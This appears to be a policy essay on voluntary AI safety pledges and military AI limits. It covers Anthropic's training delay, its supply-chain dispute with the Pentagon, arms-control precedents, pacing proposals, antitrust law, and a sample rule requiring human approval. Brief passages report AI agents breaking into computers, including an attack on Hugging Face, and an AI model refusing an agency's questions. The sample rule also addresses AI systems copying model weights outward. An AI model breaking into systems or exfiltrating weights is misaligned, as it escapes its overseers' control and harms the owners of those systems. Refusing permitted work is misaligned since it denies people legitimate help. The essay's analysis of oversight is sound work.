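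Anthropic's case is harder to explain this way. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress on safety. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in the essay.

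Anthropic was therefore slowing down on its own, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first.

The delay seems smaller given how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR had estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Only one stage of training was delayed, but even if all of Anthropic's work had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would have brought as much progress at that rate as 92 weeks did previously.

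Investors did not seem to mind either. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, so this is weak evidence. But if investors do not punish a short delay, a company can accept one without a pledge from its rivals. The six weeks do not show whether Anthropic would accept a delay long enough to lose its place.

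### What can be said about armed forces

No one has scored the endorsing states on the Political Declaration's ten measures the way Wang and colleagues scored companies. The talks among those states, where they might have compared their progress, stopped in 2025. The remaining evidence is mostly national policy, which may have little to do with the Declaration.

In November 2024 Britain's defence ministry published a directive on dependable AI that assigns responsibility for AI risks to named senior people and requires teams to assess those risks. These requirements are close to what the Declaration asks for. But the directive puts into practice ethical principles that Britain adopted in 2022, before the Declaration existed, so the ministry might well have issued it without the Declaration.

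The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy and its unpublished April doctrine both put more emphasis on speed. Neither document breaks the Declaration, which never required a person to approve a strike. A state can therefore change its earlier practice considerably and still comply with the text.

AI helped to select targets in the 2026 US campaign against Iran, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of the strikes killed many civilians. Journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in one strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that the use did not "even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision.

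By his account, the company's limit held because it concerned only who decides. The Declaration's measures on care and training address how well the person deciding could judge the target. Without the targeting records, nobody can say whether the United States followed those measures.

China did not endorse the Declaration and so cannot breach it. Its main specific promise is the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which is hard to verify because China's launch procedures are secret. US officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military, and Z.ai and Alibaba deny it. Even if true, the accusations would not show whether China has kept its promise, since the Lima sentence does not restrict what companies supply.

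### When a company's limit met a state's demand

The best-documented test of a limit on military AI is a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Talks broke down, and in late February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

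Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The designations hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of one contract, because they allowed the government to bar other contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with opposite results.

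| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can be the source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the designation, according to the court | Retaliation for the company's public statements | The company's refusal to accept a contract term |
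| Effect | A permanent injunction against this designation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the California judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court distinguished the two laws. It read the second as requiring no hostile intent and did not say that the California judge was wrong. The dissenting judge thought both laws required hostile intent.

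The government had a serious practical argument that soldiers might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The court found the concern about soldiers' safety reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). There is also a democratic argument that an elected government, not a private supplier, should decide how its forces fight within the law.

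Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, however, that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed government version of Claude. The democratic argument also doesn't justify everything the Pentagon did. It supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, but the Pentagon could do that without stopping its contractors from using Claude.

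Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, asked the court to reconsider. They argued that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later. They also warned that no company could keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. That warning applies well beyond Anthropic. In the earlier example, a party that breaks its promise suffers a loss L, but here the state imposed a loss, F, on the party that kept its limit. Restraint is then worth 3 − F, and cutting alone is still worth 4 − pL, so the condition for restraint becomes pL ≥ 1 + F. If F is 2, the minimum expected penalty needed for restraint rises from 1 to 3.

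The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

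By September, with the court case unresolved, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A court victory might therefore restore Anthropic's right to compete for work that other companies are already doing.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the wording of a limit may matter as much as its subject. It had accepted the Pentagon's terms by March, yet in July it said its contracts did not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to "direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound like Anthropic's and go a little further. The department may have accepted limits from OpenAI that it refused from Anthropic, or OpenAI's terms may leave more to the department's judgment. "Direct"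 and "high-stakes" both need interpretation, and a limit restrains the customer much less if the customer interprets it.

The Political Declaration helped neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon. It permits autonomous weapons if a state develops them with care, so Anthropic could not argue that the Pentagon's request would break a US promise.

### What Responsible Care and older treaties suggest

Other industries made voluntary safety pledges long before AI companies did. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that members of its main trade association had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for differences such as size, and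 found that members improved more slowly. It concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored far higher than other companies in the study by Wang and colleagues, which makes the AI record look better, but the two studies measured different things. King and Lenox could measure pollution itself, because US law required plants inside and outside the programme to report it. Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what they chose to publish, and all of those companies had signed. Large companies that care about their image may simply publish more.

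The break-ins of 2026 are closer to a measure of real harm. All four companies involved had signed the Seoul commitments, but that does not prove the commitments useless either. Anthropic found its three cases by searching 141,000 test runs, and a developer that never searched would have had none to report. A comparison like King and Lenox's would need a law that made every developer search and report in the same way.

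Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign, and may comply so readily because those treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had inferred that enforcement matters little because states usually keep their treaties even without much of it. Downs and his co-authors call an agreement "deep" if it makes its parties act very differently from how they would without it. Deep agreements usually increase the reward for cheating, so they need stronger punishment.

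In the earlier example, the temptation to cut was 1. If a shallower promise reduces it to 0.1, an expected penalty of 0.1 is enough, and nearly everyone complies. Their compliance doesn't show what they would do if the temptation rose back to 1.

Much of the record fits this argument. All 16 companies in the White House study published what their models could do, and 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a framework. The promise to stop required much more of companies, and four leading ones have weakened it. On the military side, the Political Declaration mostly restated what the United States already did, so even perfect American compliance would have revealed little. The theory can also account for Mistral and Z.ai. Writing a framework takes little effort, but if a company faces no consequences for not publishing one, even that effort may be enough to deter it.

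Anthropic's contract dispute fits less well. Its limits were deep, and no one would have punished the company for giving them up. It kept them even though the government punished it for doing so, within days of deciding to drop its pledge to pause. Anthropic probably kept the limits but not the pledge partly because the limits put less of its business at risk. Refusing two uses of Claude threatened part of that business, and the company could still raise $81 billion that November. A long pause while its rivals continued would have threatened nearly all of it.

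## Choosing and combining features of the two models

Anthropic kept two narrow limits on military use and gave up its much broader pledge to pause. Anyone drafting a new commitment must make a similar choice about scope and decide who should join, how exact the wording should be, whether the promise depends on what rivals do, and who should move first.

| Option | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
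|---|---|---|
| Few parties | They can agree quickly and watch one another | An outsider overtakes them |
| Many parties | Fewer rivals are free to exploit the others' restraint | The wording weakens to suit the most reluctant |
| General principle | It covers cases nobody foresaw | Each party interprets it in its own favour |
| Measurable act | Others can say whether it happened | Parties move to something harmful just outside the definition |
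| Unconditional promise | It still applies when a rival goes ahead | The party that keeps it may fall behind and then abandon it |
| Promise that applies while rivals match it | Nobody has to restrain alone | One lapse or false alarm can release everyone |
| Companies first | They know the technology and can act within weeks | They choose terms that suit them, and legislators lose interest |
| Governments first | A law also binds unwilling companies | Laws take years, and a government may want its own companies to win |

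### Few parties or many

An agreement between two parties is enough when the danger is a misunderstanding between them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and deliver. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the first hotline, which was working by the end of August. It carried text because speech is easier to misunderstand, and each side wrote in its own language.

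The hotline proved useful in June 1967, even though it did not limit any weapons. During a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack, so that nobody would think the United States was joining the war.

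The 2026 channel for AI incidents has a similar purpose, but Johnson knew whose aircraft they were and where they were going. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, the US government might not know at first whose they were. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate. The channel also requires someone to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

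Agreements to limit the technology itself are harder to confine to a few participants, because an outsider can gain from the others' restraint. Dean Ball of OpenAI still thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since many other countries would follow them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the same two countries that would restrict the scale of AI training and some AI research, with verification as a central element. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that any arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

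The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for combining a large membership with international inspections. It has 193 parties, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites.

1. Each state passes a law that binds the companies on its territory.
2. The state declares plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities.
3. Inspectors visit a selection of those plants to check records and equipment, and sometimes to take samples.
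4. The plant can protect trade secrets, for example by covering equipment that is irrelevant to the inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gave states an economic reason to join, since it has forbidden its parties to trade certain listed chemicals with non-members since 2000. The American chemical industry supported ratification partly because it did not want to lose those markets. An AI agreement could copy this feature by restricting sales of advanced chips to countries that do not join.

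Even this system has limits. US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Any party can request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site, but no state is known to have done so. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had continued to use chemical weapons.

The comparison between chemical weapons inspections and AI is weakest in what inspectors look for, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models like the list of chemicals. The chemical weapons ban also left chemical companies' main business alone, since they did not sell nerve gas. A limit on frontier training would restrict AI companies' main product, so they would probably resist it much harder.

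### A principle or a measurable act

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement shows that two rivals can agree to limit measurable acts. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other at close range, and some collided. The two navies then negotiated rules. Ships may not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Ships signal their intentions, and each side gives several days' notice of exercises that could endanger others. The navies report collisions to each other and meet every year to discuss complaints.

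The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail. Dangerous encounters became rarer, though they did not stop, and the annual meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War. A captain could see a gun turning towards him and photograph it, so the two navies could argue about evidence rather than intentions. Neither side gained much from a collision, which made the problem a trust dilemma.

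The precedent fits software poorly because there is no gun barrel for an opponent to photograph. A country that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid can't easily tell whether the agent is exploring, rehearsing an attack or starting one. The precedent fits uncrewed ships and aircraft much better, because other crews can see what they do. Two navies could extend the rules to these craft by agreeing, for example, that no uncrewed vessel will point a weapon at a crewed one.

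A party can also meet a measurable requirement without fulfilling its purpose, as when an officer approves every strike but has only 72 seconds for each. A general principle such as "appropriate human judgment" covers that case but lets the army decide what the principle means. A text can combine the two by stating the principle as its purpose and then naming the acts that every party must perform, however it interprets the principle.

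### Matching the other side

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 are the main example of rivals matching each other's arms cuts without a treaty. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its smaller nuclear weapons, and a treaty would have taken too long. On 27 September President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

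Thousands of weapons left service under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. George H. W. Bush publicly asked for a Soviet response but did not make his main steps depend on one. He could go first because the United States had little further use for many of the weapons. However, the initiatives did not provide for inspections, and the US government has since accused Russia of failing to complete its part.

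Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators followed a similar course, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. But a company can withdraw an evaluator's access in minutes, whereas a state needs time and money to replace a dismantled warhead. The initiatives also came as the Cold War was ending, while Anthropic made its promise as competition in AI was growing.

Some promises depend on a rival's position. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and assist a safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project comes close to artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI is left to judge the rival's values. More commonly, a promise depends on all rivals restraining themselves too, a condition that becomes fragile as their number grows.

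Suppose a promise lapses if any rival drops a safeguard, and each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its safeguard for a year. With one rival, the promise has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year. The chance is 73 per cent with three rivals and 43 per cent with eight. If the promise can survive one of the eight dropping its safeguard, the chance rises to 81 per cent. A drafter who needs such a condition should therefore name the rivals that matter and allow for a single failure. The condition should also require evidence and a waiting period before anyone is released, because a false accusation would otherwise do as much damage as a breach.

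Making an inexpensive safeguard conditional on rivals adopting it too does more harm than good. A company that logs what its AI agents do loses very little if its rival keeps no logs, and it sets a bad example for its rival if it stops.

### Who should move first

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a three-step plan that starts with companies and ends with a global agreement. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, not halting training or technical progress.

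1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

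The steps do not have to come in this order, but the first makes the others easier to verify. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what the second might contain. For example, if a model can break into computers at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could continue. Companies could also limit the computing power they use, the structure of their training runs, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

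Amodei argues that one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend the time on alignment. He also thinks coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead. That would appeal to the United States but give China little reason to join, since it would be agreeing to stay behind.

Employees of frontier AI companies took a different approach in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. IFP, an American think tank, later put the number at more than 1,300.

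The limited request helped attract people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter's wording was too soft about the danger of extinction and that its "security measures" would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz shared some of his reservations but thought a blunter letter would have lost important signatures. On one early count, the signatories made up only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3 per cent of OpenAI's, although they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

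Others would begin with domestic law. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that serious domestic regulation may be better placed before international coordination, reversing the order in the project's earlier plan, *AI 2040*. A government that already tests its companies' models would have something to show a foreign partner. IFP wants Washington to use its dialogue with China now to draft joint guidelines and prepare methods of verification. These proposals are compatible, because a government can work on verification with other countries while its legislature debates a bill.

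The Trump administration has so far let AI companies police themselves at home. On the first day of his second term, Trump repealed a Biden-era order on AI risks, and his administration has since cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's essay and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" at the signing of the White House Accord, Basu reported.

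China's objection is about who would set the terms. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's second step does leave China out until companies in democracies have agreed among themselves.

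But Beijing does not seem to oppose every restriction on its own companies. Its officials have visited Chinese AI developers to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, according to Lee and Hedlin. Lee and Hedlin also describe an early framework from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia, which sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model fully, must stage or restrict access to a yellow one, and must hold back a red one for review. China might accept a shared scheme of this kind more readily than a general slowdown proposed by an American company.

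### Do voluntary pacts delay law?

David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He feared that it left companies too much freedom when new models were arriving within weeks of each other. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. If legislators wait to see whether a pact works before they regulate, the companies in it have a reason to say it does.

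The same companies have also asked for regulation. By July 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all published proposals for it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In his September essay Amodei calls regulation of every US frontier company the most effective way to pace development, because it also covers unwilling companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes that passage and suggests another motive, since new companies would struggle to afford compliance with rules that large ones can. Both could be right, because a rule can reduce a danger and also protect the companies that helped to write it.

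It is unclear whether voluntary promises delay law, since California's SB 53 built on safety frameworks that some companies had first adopted voluntarily. A drafter can reduce the risk of delay by giving the pact an expiry date and requiring signatories to publish their results some months before that date. Legislators would then have a deadline and some evidence, and companies that wanted to renew the pact would have to defend it.

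### What competition law allows

Most of the antitrust risk to company pacts comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds, including agreements simply to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se.

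The danger depends on the design. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis suggests how each version would fare.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
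| Developers agree to pause together | High, because it resembles an agreement to limit output | Effective monitoring and penalties also help to prove the agreement |
| One auditor tests every developer, and a failure pauses them all | Lower, but still real | One company's failure restricts another's products |
| A law requires tests and pauses | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | A legislature has to pass it |

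Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could reply that the possible harm is much greater and falls mostly on outsiders, but Felstead notes that they might spend years in court before learning whether that argument would succeed. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

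AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes current and former officials of both parties who doubt that an exemption is needed. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concrete concern.

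Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption, but many wanted guidance. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently expects to challenge a plan. Such guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, although a court may find it persuasive.

In similar guidance in 2014, the government said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq regards that statement as a good precedent for sharing information about AI models' weaknesses, incidents and defences. It is poorly suited to agreements about release dates, computing power or the pace of development, on which pacing most depends.

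A company pact is therefore safest when it sets a common standard for safety work and leaves each company to choose its own products and timetable. Such a pact could cover joint testing methods and incident reports, but a drafter who wants companies to decide jointly to delay a model should probably ask for a law.

### One rule, written twice

The following rule requires a person to approve certain irreversible actions. It avoids limits on products or weapons, so companies could adopt it without agreeing to delay anything, and armed forces could adopt it without reducing their arsenals. Here is a version for an armed force:

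> No AI system shall release a weapon at a target on land unless an officer has approved that target. The officer shall examine the target, and no other, for at least ten minutes. If friendly troops are under fire, their commander may reduce this to two minutes. The force shall log the target, the evidence, the officer's name, the times and any use of the shorter period, and shall keep the log for ten years. It shall give the inspector general a digital fingerprint of each day's log by the next morning. Every month it shall publish the number of approvals, the hours officers spent on them and the number of shorter reviews. The government may suspend this rule only after 30 days' public notice.

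And one for a company:

> No AI system the company operates will copy a frontier model's weights to an outside computer, or use an attack tool on one, unless an employee has approved that action. The employee must not report to the team making the request, and must have written consent from the computer's owner. The employee will spend at least one hour examining that request alone. The company will log the request, the evidence, the employee's name and the times, and keep the log for ten years. It will give its external evaluator a digital fingerprint of each day's log by the next morning. Every month it will publish the number of requests, approvals and hours of review. The company will include this rule in the safety framework that California law requires it to follow.

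The five questions give different answers for each.

| Question | Armed force | Company |
|---|---|---|
| What does it promise? | One officer's attention for each land target, for a minimum time | One independent employee's attention for each of two kinds of action |
| What would a breach cost? | Disciplinary action at home and perhaps an ally's refusal to help | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, as well as lost customers |
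| Would anyone outside see it? | Victims see the strike but not the approval; inconsistent monthly figures may reveal a breach | The owner of the outside computer may notice, and the evaluator can check the log |
| How would it hold? | Worst in a fast war, when commanders have reason to overuse the shorter period | Worst when agents make so many requests that reviewers hold up the work |
| What is worth copying? | The monthly hours | The reviewer's independence from the team |

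The class of action that the rule covers has to change most between the military and corporate versions. Strikes are irreversible because they kill people, and copying model weights is too, because nobody can reliably recall the copies. The words "on land" exclude from the military rule the interception of incoming missiles, which systems such as Patriot must carry out in less than ten minutes. They also exclude attacks on ships and aircraft, which is a serious gap. A second rule with different time limits would have to cover those attacks.

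The phrase "that the company operates" excludes customers' use of the model from the company's rule. Without that phrase, the rule would cover a military customer's use, and the company would face the kind of dispute that Anthropic had with the Pentagon. A company that wants to restrict its customers needs a separate contract with them.

The approver differs because the two organisations have different conflicts of interest. The officer who approves a strike has to belong to the chain of command, or nobody would be clearly responsible for it. In a company, the main danger is a manager with a release date to meet, so the reviewer should report to someone else.

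The company's version has no two-minute exception. Soldiers under fire may die while an officer reviews a target, but a company that waits an hour to copy its weights loses only an hour. If its agents make 20 such requests a day, the reviews take 20 hours, or the working day of two and a half employees. A frontier company can easily afford the staff time whatever its rivals do, so the rule has no matching condition.

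The military version also does not depend on rivals matching it, because a rival's careless strikes do not make one's own targets easier to judge. It instead has a notice period, so that rivals and allies can respond before the practice changes. The legislature should put the rule into a statute, since a later government could cancel an ordinary order. The last sentence of the company's version similarly makes its rule more binding by giving California's attorney general something to enforce, although the company could still openly remove the rule.

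The monthly figures can expose some breaches without revealing any targets. Suppose a force reports 18,000 approvals in a month and 1,500 officer-hours of review. At ten minutes each, these approvals would take 3,000 hours. Even if every emergency review took only two minutes, at least 11,250 approvals must have received the shorter review. If the force reports only 2,000 emergencies, it has broken the rule or its figures are wrong.

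The fingerprint can't show that the log was accurate or complete to begin with. An army could also run a second system that keeps no log. A rival would have little reason to trust another country's inspector general, so the military version reassures legislators and allies more than it reassures a rival.

A minimum review time does not guarantee attention, because an officer can stare at a screen for ten minutes and then approve whatever the software recommends. The inspector general or evaluator can test for this by inserting some requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, with safeguards to prevent anyone from carrying them out. If a reviewer approves 15 out of 20 of these requests, the review may be worthless even if the log is perfect.
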